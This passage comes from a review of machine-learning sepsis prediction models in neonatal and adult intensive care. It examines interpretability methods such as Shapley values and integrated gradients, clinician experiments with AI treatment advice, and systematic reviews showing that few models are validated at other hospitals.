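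*Cardiorespiratory signatures of necrotizing enterocolitis* applied POWS to 3,914 infants in four units, 13% of whom had late-onset sepsis and 5% necrotizing enterocolitis. The AUROC was 0.804 for sepsis and 0.758 for necrotizing enterocolitis, even though POWS had not been trained on the latter. POWS thus detects a reaction that severe illnesses share. This is useful at the bedside, but doctors cannot tell from an alarm which illness to treat. If the four units include the original three, the sepsis result is not a new external test.

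### Models built from health records

HeRO and POWS need a continuous feed from the bedside monitor, which most electronic records do not store. Masino and colleagues tested how well a model could predict sepsis from routine hourly entries. They used data from 618 infants at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia who had 1,188 sepsis evaluations. The culture grew a known pathogen in 110 evaluations. In another 265 it was negative, but doctors gave antibiotics for at least five days.

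For each case, the researchers took data from the 44 hours ending four hours before the evaluation. As controls, they used 1,100 randomly chosen windows at least ten days away from any evaluation. They trained eight kinds of model on up to 36 features. Most reached an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.83 for culture-positive sepsis, and logistic regression performed as well as any of the others. At a sensitivity of 80%, the best specificity was 72% and the positive predictive value was 23%, in a dataset where 9% of the windows came from sepsis cases.

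The ten-day rule makes this an easy comparison because it excludes the hours around the 813 evaluations that ended in neither outcome, when an infant looked septic but was not. A system in clinical use would also run during those hours, and many of its false alarms would probably come from them.

Masino and colleagues explain their regression through its weights. The largest by far is 1.85, for having a central venous line, which multiplies the predicted odds of sepsis by about 6.4. This makes medical sense because bacteria can enter the blood along the line. But a line usually stays in for days, so like birth weight it helps identify infants at risk but is little help in predicting when they will fall ill. Low blood pressure, low platelets and a high share of immature white cells also raised the predicted risk.

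This dataset also has informative missingness. Staff had no recent white cell count for 74% of the control windows, compared with 45% of the culture-positive ones. The researchers filled each gap with the average of the whole dataset, so a flexible model could use a value exactly at the average as a sign that nobody had ordered the test. The effect seems small, since one model's AUROC fell only from 0.86 to 0.84 when they removed gestational age, postnatal age and the features that were mostly missing. It stayed at 0.84 when they also removed existing illnesses, nurses' assessments and catheters, leaving mostly vital signs and a few blood chemistry results.

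An older model listed in *Prediction modelling in the early detection of neonatal sepsis* (2022) gives similar evidence. One version used vital signs, sex and birth weight, and another could also use blood counts. Their AUROCs were 0.763 and 0.767 on held-out patients from the same hospital. Both were above 0.86 on the training patients, and the drop shows how easily a model overfits a small neonatal dataset. At the chosen threshold, the version without blood tests detected only a third of the septic infants, but two-thirds of its alarms were correct. EASP detects a larger share of septic infants, but more of its alarms are false.

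Reviews, however, have found blood tests useful for prediction. *Machine learning applications on neonatal sepsis treatment* (2023) lists C-reactive protein, white cells and platelets among the strongest predictors across neonatal studies, along with gestational age, heart rate and breathing. C-reactive protein rarely ranked high in the adult models. The difference probably arises because many neonatal models assess infants whom doctors have already tested for suspected sepsis, which is closer to diagnosis than to prediction.

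Most of the record-based studies use data from one hospital. Song, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *A Predictive Model Based on Machine Learning*, trained a model to predict late-onset sepsis from routine vital signs in MIMIC-III, the Boston database also used in the study with seven sepsis criteria. Badran, Al-Smadi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning–Based Prediction of Culture-Confirmed Neonatal Sepsis*, used past records from a single tertiary unit.

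### How the neonatal evidence differs from the adult evidence

| Model | Infants | Infants with sepsis | What a doctor can inspect | Test at other hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeRO, Moorman and colleagues | 2,989 | 737 | Heart rate trace and five-day trend | External validation, then a randomised trial at nine hospitals |
| POWS, Kausch and colleagues | 2,494 | 278 | Regression with seven features, overall ranking | Two hospitals, AUROC 0.79 at both |
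| Record-based models, Masino and colleagues | 618 | 92 with a positive culture | Regression weights | None |

In adult care, developers have mostly moved towards larger models with explanations added afterwards, and have tested them on past patient records. The strongest neonatal evidence is for a small model that can be understood without added explanations, and that evidence includes results on deaths as well as AUROCs. The simpler approach has not obviously reduced accuracy by much. Logistic regression roughly matched boosted trees in both Virginia and Philadelphia, perhaps because a few hundred septic infants are too few for a flexible model to show an advantage.

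The trial's mortality result cannot be credited to the newer models. POWS detects much the same pattern as HeRO and has also performed well at two other hospitals, but it is not known whether it saves lives, and Kausch and colleagues call for a multicentre trial to find out. The boosted-tree models with Shapley values, which most resemble EASP, have the highest neonatal AUROCs but have been tested least often outside the hospitals that built them.

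## Whether the explanations are accurate and whether they help clinicians

A doctor who doubts a HeRO score can look at the heart rate trace it is based on. Doctors can't check Shapley values and relevance scores in the same way, and these explanations can fail in three ways. An explanation may misdescribe the model's calculation. It may describe the calculation correctly but mislead the doctor about the patient. Or it may be accurate about both and still not improve anyone's decisions.

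### Why two methods can rank the same patient's variables differently

Suppose an invented model adds 12 percentage points to the predicted risk if creatinine or urea is high, and 4 points if the heart rate is fast. Creatinine and urea both rise when the kidneys fail. One patient has all three abnormalities, and two methods explain the extra 16 points, both treating an unknown value as normal:

| Method | Creatinine | Urea | Heart rate |
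|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Fall in risk after removing one variable | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Removing either creatinine or urea alone doesn't change the output, because the other still triggers the 12 points. Heart rate therefore ranks last by the first method and first by the second. Both calculations are correct, but Shapley values divide the whole output among the variables, while the second method measures how much the output depends on one variable when all the others stay in place.

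Correlated inputs also make it unclear what "not knowing" a variable means. Suppose another model adds 12 points for high creatinine and doesn't use urea, and the two always rise together. If the explanation program replaces an unknown creatinine with a normal value, creatinine gets all 12 points. If the program instead estimates the unknown creatinine from the urea, a high urea alone produces the 12 points, so the two variables get 6 each, even though the model doesn't use urea.

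The first option stays closer to what the model computes, but it gives the model combinations of values that patients rarely have, such as very high urea with normal creatinine. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) accept that attackers can fool SHAP, the usual software for Shapley values, and repeat the advice to keep unrealistic samples out of the calculation. For EASP, Yang and colleagues describe an unknown feature as a missing one, but a missing lactate in their data means that nobody ran the test. If their description is taken literally, the Shapley value for lactate partly compares a tested patient with an untested one.

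Many methods for neural networks compare the patient with a reference patient, called the baseline. One of them is integrated gradients, which Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, define as

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ⁰) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x⁰ + α(x − x⁰)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

Here F is the model's output, x is the patient's input values, and x⁰ is the baseline values. As α goes from 0 to 1, the inputs move in a straight line from the baseline values to the patient's, and the integral averages how steeply the output changes with input i along that line. The attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the patient and its output for the baseline.

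If the model is a simple weighted sum, the integral is just the weight. Suppose a risk score rises by 0.1 for each extra heartbeat per minute and by 2 for each degree of temperature, and the patient has a heart rate of 110 and a temperature of 38.0 °C. The leading variable depends on the baseline:

| Baseline | Heart rate | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Average patient (85 beats, 37.0 °C) | 2.5 | 2.0 |
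| The same patient yesterday (105 beats, 36.8 °C) | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| Zero for both | 11 | 76 |

The baseline in the last row makes no sense as a raw value, though developers usually scale their data so that zero means average. The first two baselines are both reasonable, so a doctor who doesn't know which was used can't tell whether a large share for temperature means "higher than in most patients" or "higher than yesterday".

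Filled-in values add another source of error. Suppose a patient had a lactate of 4.0 yesterday and no test today, and the program fills the gap with the dataset average of 1.8. An explanation that compares the patient with the average patient gives lactate an attribution of zero, while one that compares today with yesterday shows a falling lactate that lowers the risk, although nobody measured a fall. Rosnati and Fortuin's chart had this flaw because it showed an inferred prothrombin time as evidence against sepsis.

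### Tests of faithfulness on intensive-care data

An explanation is faithful if the inputs it ranks highest are the ones that most affect the model's output. Researchers usually test this by removing inputs. If a model predicts a risk of 0.70 and removing the top-ranked inputs lowers it to 0.40, the comprehensiveness is the difference, 0.30. If removing all the other inputs instead lowers it only to 0.65, the sufficiency is 0.05. A faithful explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Shashikumar and colleagues measured something close to comprehensiveness in their masking test on DeepAISE.

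Fan and colleagues ran the fullest comparison on data of this kind. They trained three networks on MIMIC-IV for each of three tasks: predicting death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes). They then explained about 1,000 samples with six methods and a control that ranked inputs at random. The table shows how often each method scored better than the control and better than Shapley values. The attention method works only on the six networks that have attention layers.

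| Method | Better than random | Better than Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weighted by gradients | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 9 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Shapley values (Kernel SHAP) | 9 of 9 | – |
| GIM, a gradient method designed for language models | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT, which passes differences back layer by layer | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 2 of 9 |

LIME, one of the most common methods in the sepsis literature, did worse than random ranking in a third of the comparisons. Fan and colleagues used 200 samples per explanation, and LIME might do better with more. Shapley values always did better than the control, but Fan and colleagues estimated them with Kernel SHAP, a slow approximation that works on any model. Yang and colleagues used the exact algorithm for trees, so this result is only weak evidence about EASP.

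Fan and colleagues advise against both LIME and Kernel SHAP, partly because of the computing time. Kernel SHAP would take an estimated 300 hours to explain 137,778 predictions of death. That is a problem for auditing a whole hospital's records, but the time per prediction is about eight seconds, which would be acceptable for a single alarm.

*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) reports the size of such effects for a model that predicts death on MIMIC-III. Removing the tenth of the inputs that integrated gradients ranked highest changed the prediction by 0.057 (comprehensiveness), while removing the other nine-tenths changed it by 0.164 (sufficiency), almost three times as much. A doctor who saw only the top tenth would have missed most of what produced the risk. Averaged over several cut-offs, comprehensiveness was 0.100 for attention,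 0.086 for both integrated gradients and a gradient version of SHAP, and 0.028 for DynaMask, which was designed for time series. The paper's new method scored 0.149, though developers tend to pick tests on which their method does well.

These tests also have to replace the removed inputs with other values, so their results depend on much the same choice as the attributions being tested. They can still show when a method does no better than chance. Nobody has published such a test for xAI-EWS, although its use of the z-plus rule makes one especially important.

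When a model produces a new risk every hour, later observations can influence the explanation for an earlier hour. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025) examined explanations around episodes of circulatory failure and found that this often happens with methods that remove or shuffle inputs. At the bedside there are no later observations, so the problem mainly affects charts made from old records, which developers publish and show to doctors for comment.

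Explanations can also differ because the models they explain differ. Stenwig and colleagues trained several models to predict death in intensive care and compared their Shapley rankings. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, the rankings often differed and "did in multiple cases not correspond to common medical theory". If two models predict about equally well for different reasons, at most one set of reasons can match the biology, even though each explanation might be faithful to its own model.

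### True of the model, misleading about the patient

A lactate order shows how a faithful explanation can mislead. Suppose a model has learned from these 1,000 invented patient-hours:

| | Hours | Followed by sepsis | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lactate test ordered | 900 | 18 | 2% |
| Test ordered, normal result | 70 | 7 | 10% |
| Test ordered, high result | 30 | 12 | 40% |
| All hours | 1,000 | 37 | 3.7% |

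Staff order a lactate test when a patient looks unwell, so the order raises the predicted risk whatever the result. Even a normal result is associated with five times the risk seen when no test is ordered. For a patient with a normal lactate of 1.1, the model starts at the average risk of 3.7%. The order raises the estimate to 19%, the rate among all tested hours, and the normal result then lowers it to 10%. A display that combined both steps under "lactate" would show that lactate added 6.3 points.

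An explanation that says a lactate of 1.1 raised the risk describes the model correctly, because the model would have predicted 2% if the test had not been ordered. But a doctor who reads it may look for a problem that the result has just made less likely, or may decide that the model is broken. It would be better to show the order (+15.3) and the result (−9.0) in separate rows. The doctor could then see that the alarm mostly reflects the suspicion that led a colleague to order the test.

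Neither display describes a cause of sepsis. Cancelling the lactate test would lower the predicted risk from 10% to 2% without making the patient any less ill. If the hospital began testing everyone, and the 900 untested hours all produced normal results, the model would raise the predicted risk for those hours from 2% to 10%, even though the patients had not changed. An alarm set at 8% would then sound in all 900 hours, and lactate would appear in every explanation.

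The same reasoning applies to treatments. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a 2026 review of models for septic patients in intensive care, found explanations in 64 studies. It warns that a high share for lactate, ventilation or drugs that raise blood pressure may reflect how sick the patient is or the response to treatment. In SEPRES, antibiotics were among the most important inputs, and a doctor who mistook them for a cause might withhold them. *To explain or not to explain?*, a paper on decision-support systems, also warns that clinicians may read such associations as causal. Clinicians could misread Yang and colleagues' ranking of the interval between oxygen measurements in the same way.

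### Experiments with clinicians treating sepsis

Most experiments that measured decisions about sepsis tested treatment advice, not alarms. The usual example is the AI Clinician, a program trained on MIMIC-III that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose doses for 16 cases each on a computer. Depending on the case, a doctor saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, the AI's doses, or the AI's doses with a ranking of the most important variables. The table shows how much average doses differed from those chosen without advice.

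| Information shown | Shift in fluid (ml per hour) | Shift in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 83 seconds |
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 | 83 seconds |
| AI's doses | 90 | 0.05 | 79 seconds |
| AI's doses with explanation | 85 | 0.05 | 83 seconds |

The AI's advice clearly influenced the doctors, but the explanation did not add to that influence, and the differences in time could be due to chance. The doctors rated the explanations at about 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, and their ratings did not predict how closely they followed the explained advice. Some commented that the listed variables made no physiological sense. The recommendation alone may also have already changed the doctors' decisions as much as they were willing to change them.

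In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) used the same program with 24 intensive-care clinicians, who thought aloud as they worked. The researchers chose four cases in which the AI's advice differed from common practice. Adding a chart of the five leading variables to the text recommendation raised the clinicians' ratings of the AI's usefulness by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale. It also raised their ratings of how much the AI had increased their confidence.

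Clinicians chose the AI's treatment about 42% of the time with or without an explanation, compared with 33% when they had not seen the advice. With only 24 decisions in each condition, the study could have missed a moderate effect. Agreement also appears to be a crude measure, because in the recordings half of the clinicians accepted some parts of a recommendation and rejected others, for example giving the fluid but not the vasopressor. Clinicians tended to find the cases harder when they saw explanations. One had assumed that the advice was based on central venous pressure, found urea on the chart instead, and had to work out why.

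Neither experiment tested whether explanations help doctors catch dangerous advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician chose doses for six septic patients and then saw advice that supposedly came from an AI but was written by the researchers. The advice was unsafe for two of the six patients. Physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. They said they would either stop or seek a senior opinion on 92% of the unsafe recommendations.

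The explanations probably contributed little to this, although every physician saw them, so the experiment can't measure their effect directly. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed the gaze of the 19 physicians whose eye-tracking glasses had worked. The physicians looked at the AI's screen much more often when the advice was unsafe (962 fixations compared with 704), but nearly all of the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. The four explanations on the screen received an average of 94 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, but the study was too small to confirm this difference. Physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but those who rated an explanation highly did not look at it more, a mismatch between ratings and behaviour that the 2023 experiment also found.

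The physicians in the simulation had also examined the patient and committed to a dose before they saw the advice, so they could compare it with their own decision. Doctors responding to a sepsis alarm often lack this advantage because the alarm arrives before they have thought about the patient.

Research on sepsis alarms has mostly collected opinions. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, interviewed six clinicians whose hospital used a commercial alarm from Epic, a maker of electronic records. The clinicians saw it as a competitor that announced a diagnosis without helping them reach one. The researchers built a prototype that displays the uncertainty around each prediction and suggests which missing laboratory tests would reduce it most. The clinicians liked it, but six people's approval doesn't show that it improves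 diagnosis. *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values* (2026) covers 30 doctors, nurses and other clinicians. The improvement in its title refers to their understanding and opinions of the Shapley values, not to the accuracy of their diagnoses.

The kind of explanation clinicians get may matter more than whether they get one. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) found that clinicians accepted a system's advice more readily when it came with a clinical explanation than when it came with Shapley values or no explanation. But greater acceptance helps only if the advice is right, and a well-written clinical explanation could make wrong advice more persuasive.

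### Explanations of wrong predictions

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested for that danger in the largest of these experiments, a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023. Its cases involved acute respiratory failure instead of sepsis. In 13 American states, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether patients in written cases had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. *The Hospitalist* reports that 226 saw explanations with the AI's predictions and 231 did not. The explanations were heat maps marking the areas of a chest X-ray that had influenced the model.

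Some of the models were reasonably accurate. Others had a deliberate bias, such as predicting pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an account by the researchers' own institution, gives these changes from an unaided accuracy of about 73%:

| Model | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
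| Deliberately biased | −11.3 points | No significant recovery |

The biased models' explanations highlighted plainly irrelevant features, such as low bone density in elderly patients, but clinicians still followed the predictions. Explanations added at most 1.5 points when the model was good, and they did not prevent a loss several times larger than that when the model was biased.

The result may not carry over fully to sepsis models. A heat map over the ribs takes some interpretation, whereas a list with "age: 82" at the top would show the bias in words. Cinà and colleagues defend explanations on similar grounds, arguing that a glucose value means something to a doctor while a single pixel does not. However, the variables in a sepsis explanation are usually plausible, so nobody would be alarmed to see lactate at the top of the list, even if the model had responded only to the test being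 ordered and not to its result.

Later experiments on images have found small or no gains in accuracy from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heat map as well, but the gain from adding the heat map could be due to chance. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes a 2026 *Nature Medicine* study of skin diseases, in which researchers at MIT, Stanford and Columbia compared three kinds of explanation: heat maps, similar images and text written by a language model. According to DHInsights, physicians who read the written explanations were not necessarily more accurate, but their confidence matched their accuracy better.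 That could be valuable for sepsis, because a doctor who knows that a judgement is uncertain can order another test.

### Whether clinical models need to be explainable

In *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024) argue that intensive-care doctors can't take responsibility for decisions based on a model they don't understand, and may hesitate when they need to act. They give Lauritsen and colleagues' xAI-EWS as an example of a better approach. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a review of staff opinions, lists opaque algorithms among the reasons staff distrust electronic sepsis alerts. It also lists frequent false alarms, which explanations do not reduce.

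Explanations can also help people find errors, which is the use with the strongest evidence. The Danish group found its model's error about oxygen saturation in a plot of explanations for the whole dataset. The experiments with clinicians found no comparable evidence that explaining a single prediction helps a doctor reject it if it is wrong.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, likewise accept that explanations are useful for troubleshooting and auditing, but not for reassuring doctors about individual decisions. A doctor has to guess whether an explanation is sensible, and tends to assume that the model reasons as people do. They would rather developers thoroughly validated a model's performance. An interview study on predictive alerts, *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, gives an example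 of this bias. A senior neonatal doctor preferred one explanation method because "it fits with my ground truth", but an explanation can fit a doctor's beliefs without accurately showing how the model made its prediction. Babic and colleagues, quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, call what such explanations provide "ersatz understanding".

The philosopher Alex London adds that medicine already relies on treatments that work for unknown reasons. *“Just” accuracy?* summarises this argument, and replies that fairness still requires explanations when a model helps decide who gets scarce care. The comparison with drugs is also imperfect for sepsis models, because a tablet contains the same substance in every hospital, whereas the meaning of a lactate order changes with local policy. A validation result can therefore stop being valid even if the model stays the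 same, and someone needs to know which inputs the model depends on to anticipate this.

Cinà and colleagues argue for using explanation alongside validation. They want every model validated, and argue that explanations can save effort by exposing implausible models before an expensive trial. In response to the evidence on human bias, they point out that researchers also misread p-values, yet nobody proposes abandoning statistics. Training might help, but the clinicians in the respiratory study missed errors that were plainly visible in the explanations, so supporters need to show that training works. Rejecting models that seem implausible also risks discarding one that has found something real that doctors don't yet know.

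Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, rejects both sides of this dispute. She argues that explaining a model that is too complex to follow is "likely to perpetuate bad practices", and that developers should build a readable model in the first place. A readable model such as a regression avoids the problem of faithfulness because its weights are the calculation, so no baseline or removal test is needed. For sepsis, the loss of accuracy, which is the usual objection to readable models, has often been small, although DeepAISE outperformed simpler models at every prediction horizon.

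A readable model still faces the other two problems. Logistic regression would learn from the table of lactate orders just as a neural network would, and a positive weight for an order still wouldn't mean that the order causes sepsis. *AI-driven analysis by identifying risk factors of VL relapse* summarises Ghassemi and colleagues as arguing that even a simple model can confuse people through hidden factors or too much information. But a readable model is easier to audit. A developer who finds a large weight on "lactate ordered" can remove the variable and measure the drop in performance, without first wondering whether the weight is an artefact of the explanation method.

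## What systematic reviews found about validation

Ghassemi and colleagues think developers should put thorough validation of a model ahead of explaining it. Several groups have since counted how often developers validate their models externally, at hospitals that supplied no training data. Their counts range from about one study in seven to two in five, depending on which studies they included and what they accepted as external validation. Accuracy usually fell in these tests.

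### Intensive-care models up to 2020

Moor and colleagues searched five databases for work published up to 20 July 2020. They included only peer-reviewed studies that used machine learning to predict sepsis onset in adults in intensive care, and excluded models for septic shock. Of 974 records, 22 qualified. All but one of these studies used only past patient data. The exception, by McCoy and Das, also followed current patients, but it measured deaths, length of stay and readmissions, not how well the model predicted onset.

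The 22 studies covered a narrow range of hospitals. Twelve used MIMIC, five used records from Emory, and only one had patients from outside North America and Europe. The studies were also hard to compare. Twelve defined sepsis by criteria similar to Sepsis-2, nine used Sepsis-3, and Schamoni and colleagues used doctors' judgements. The share of patients with sepsis ranged from 3.3% to 63.6%, partly because some developers discarded patients without sepsis to balance their training data. Moor and colleagues concluded that a meta-analysis would mean little, and that they could not say which method predicts sepsis best.

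They then scored 21 of the studies on 14 yes-or-no criteria. They left out the paper by Reyna and colleagues, which describes a competition and not a single model. These are some of the results:

| Criterion | Studies that met it, of 21 |
|---|---|
| More than 50 patients with sepsis | 20 |
| Valid method to prevent overfitting | 17 |
| Explanation of the predictors | 8 |
| Model settings reported | 6 |
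| Data available to other researchers | 4 |
| External validation | 3 |
| Analysis code shared | 2 |
| Code for the sepsis label shared | 2 |

The same two studies shared both kinds of code, although the MIMIC data agreement asks everyone who publishes results from the database to do so.

The studies scored between 36% and 93%. The two highest-scoring studies, one of which was the reviewers' own 2019 model, met every criterion except external validation. Kam and Kim's study, which had the highest AUROC in the review (0.99), scored 36%, as did McCoy and Das's. Half of the criteria concern reproducibility and only one concerns external validation, so a high score mainly means that other researchers could repeat the study. It is weak evidence that the model would work at another hospital.

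According to the scoring, no study both explained its predictors and validated its model externally. This slightly overstates the gap, because AISE got no credit for explanation even though it lists the leading contributors to each prediction. If AISE is counted, only one study did both.

The review is also inconsistent about which three studies had external validation. The text lists those by Mao, Nemati and Reyna, but the quality table lists Abromavičius instead of Reyna. The overview table lists the Abromavičius study as not externally validated. That study used the public PhysioNet Challenge records, so the reviewers may have credited it with the organisers' test on hidden patients. Either way, the review counts only three studies, and this count does not show how well the models performed. The competition counts as externally validated even though its leading entries scored below zero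 at the new hospital system.

The review's 22 studies do not include EASP or xAI-EWS, so its quality scores do not apply to either explainable model. The search date and the exclusion of preprints may explain their absence. The Lauritsen study in the review is an earlier neural network from the Danish group, which used Sepsis-2 labels and had an AUROC of 0.88 at 15 minutes before onset.

Moor and colleagues found hardly any reports of models that performed poorly, and they suspect that such results go unpublished. If so, the published AUROCs are too high on average, even if each study is sound.

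### How often developers test a model elsewhere

A much larger review, *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025), found 572 studies published before mid-December 2023 that used routine records to predict acute events of any kind in intensive care. Of these, 84 (14.7%) tested their model at a geographically separate hospital. Most studies predicted death, and only 81 predicted sepsis. The review gives no separate rate of external validation for sepsis, but the rate was somewhat higher for outcomes other than death (18.5%) than for death (12.5%). External validation also became more common over time, rising from 2 of 28 studies in 2018 to 32 of 134 in 2022.

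The tests drew on very few data sources. Of the 84 studies, 70 (83.3%) used MIMIC or eICU for training, testing or both, and 36 used nothing else. "External validation" often means training a model on data from one Boston hospital and testing it on data from other American intensive care units, or the reverse. Rockenschaub and colleagues object that researchers worldwide judge models largely by how well they work on that one hospital's patients. They argue that a model meant for Germany needs testing in a range of German hospitals, and that even success there would not show that it works in a poorer health system.

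Two newer reviews cover sepsis in adult inpatients generally. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Predictive Modeling for Early Detection of Sepsis in Hospitalized Patients* (Abbas, Sen and colleagues, 2025) included 52 studies and reported external validation in about 40% of them. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2026) included 34 studies. Its author affiliations include AITRICS, a Seoul company active in this field that has an interest in favorable findings, but the review's conclusions are cautious.

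| Review | What the models predict | Studies | Tested externally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moor and colleagues | Sepsis onset in intensive care | 22 | 3 (14%) |
| Rockenschaub and colleagues | Any acute deterioration in intensive care | 572 | 84 (15%) |
| Abbas and colleagues | Sepsis in adult inpatients | 52 | About 40% |
| Lee and colleagues | Sepsis in adult inpatients | 34 | 5 (15%), and 4 prospective studies |

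The figures vary partly because the reviews define external validation differently. Rockenschaub and colleagues counted only tests at a different hospital, which excluded tests on later patients from the original hospital. Those later patients could qualify under the glossary that Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025) published with *PROBAST+AI*, a tool for appraising prediction studies, because it requires only that the patients' data played no part in development. Lee and colleagues put external and multicentre validation in one category, but a multicentre test is not external if the same hospitals also supplied the training data. The figure of 40% may therefore include tests that a stricter definition would exclude.

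Models for patients who already have sepsis show a similar range. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit* found external validation in 27 of 75 studies, again mostly with MIMIC and eICU, and prospective evidence in three studies. In *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis* (2026), only 11 of 84 studies included development, internal validation and external validation.

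### How far accuracy falls

Rockenschaub and colleagues estimated that, across the models with an external test, the AUROC fell by 0.037 on average (95% interval 0.027 to 0.052). A model that starts at 0.85 would then rank about 19 of every 100 pairs of patients wrongly instead of 15. The loss exceeded 0.05 in 49.5% of cases, and the largest was 0.391. The AUROC rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5% of cases, including BOBM. Rockenschaub and colleagues attribute such gains to differences between the patients, which make the internal and external scores incomparable.

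The average fall of 0.037 could overestimate or underestimate how much a new model will lose. When a study compared several algorithms, the reviewers recorded the one that did best in internal validation. Chance usually inflates the best score a little, so part of the later fall would have appeared with any new patients, even at the same hospital. On the other hand, developers who publish an external test may have designed their models to work at other hospitals, and the untested majority may lose more. The reviewers also used a statistical method that gives extreme results little weight, so a few very large falls barely affect the average. Only 81 of the 572 studies predicted sepsis, so the average is only a rough guide to sepsis models.

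Abbas and colleagues report a loss of 5 to 10 percentage points for sepsis models. The example they describe in most detail, a model based on blood counts, fell 3 to 7 points, from 0.872 to between 0.805 and 0.845. These estimates are larger than the average for intensive care as a whole, but they come from far fewer studies, and the reviewers did not formally pool them.

A review that pools only AUROCs can also miss a large practical failure. Rockenschaub and colleagues note that AUROCs in the PhysioNet Challenge fell only mildly at the new hospital system, system C, but the predictions there had lower utility than no predictions at all. This fits the suspicion that badly set alarm thresholds explain much of the entries' failure at system C.

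Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest also training a model on the new hospital's data alone, to help tell whether a score fell because the original model transferred poorly or because the new patients are harder to predict. The new model's score gives a rough ceiling on performance there. For the SEPRES trees, that ceiling was 0.92, about halfway between their scores in Boston and at Ruijin. About half of the fall would therefore have occurred even with a model built for Ruijin, although the ceiling is uncertain because Ruijin had few patients.

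### Testing over the whole stay

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A methodological systematic review of validation and performance of sepsis real-time prediction*, examined how results change under continuous evaluation of the whole stay, which they call full-window validation. They reviewed 91 studies of models that update their predictions in real time, and report these medians in their abstract:

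| Measure and test | Median |
|---|---|
| AUROC, 6 hours before onset | 0.886 |
| AUROC, 12 hours before onset | 0.861 |
| AUROC, whole stay, external validation | 0.783 |
| Utility score, internal validation | 0.381 |
| Utility score, external validation | −0.164 |

The medians come from different sets of studies, so the table doesn't compare the same models on increasingly difficult tests. Still, the medians change in the same direction as the results of the Danish group's experiment with predictions every six hours.

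The negative median utility score is the most worrying result here, because it means the typical model did worse than using no model. But the score comes from the PhysioNet Challenge, so many of the external results probably come from hospital system C. If so, the median mostly reflects the performance of many similar models at one hospital system.

Wang and colleagues consider two kinds of measure necessary, one for a model's overall performance and one for its outcomes. Only 54.9% of the 91 studies reported both and also tested the whole stay. Using AUROC and utility together, Wang and colleagues identified top-performing models in 18.7% of studies. They also found that models with hand-designed features performed significantly better. EASP, which has 168 such features, fits that pattern. A comparison across studies cannot show that the features caused the better performance, because teams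 that design features carefully may do other things carefully too.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data* (Singla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) was far more selective. It included eight of 164 full articles, among them those on AISE, DeepAISE and SEPRES, and did not pool the results. The abstract says AUROCs generally ranged from 0.83 to above 0.95, but a table in the paper lists 0.76 for two models, one in external validation and the other predicting sepsis a day before onset. The abstract gives too favourable an impression because its range leaves out these results from harder tests. Singla and colleagues also argue that a model with an AUROC of 0.88 that reliably warns four hours earlier may be more useful than one with 0.93 that warns late or too often.

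### What PROBAST and PROBAST+AI assess

Reviewers need a way to judge whether a reported AUROC is believable. The usual tool is PROBAST, the Prediction model Risk Of Bias Assessment Tool, which dates from 2019. It has 20 questions in four domains, and each domain corresponds to problems that have already appeared in sepsis studies:

- **Participants:** exclusions that a working system could not make, such as the Danish group's exclusion of short admissions.
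- **Predictors:** blood results with a recorded time before anyone could have read them.
- **Outcome:** circular sepsis labels.
- **Analysis:** overfitting to a small dataset, or an AUROC reported without calibration.

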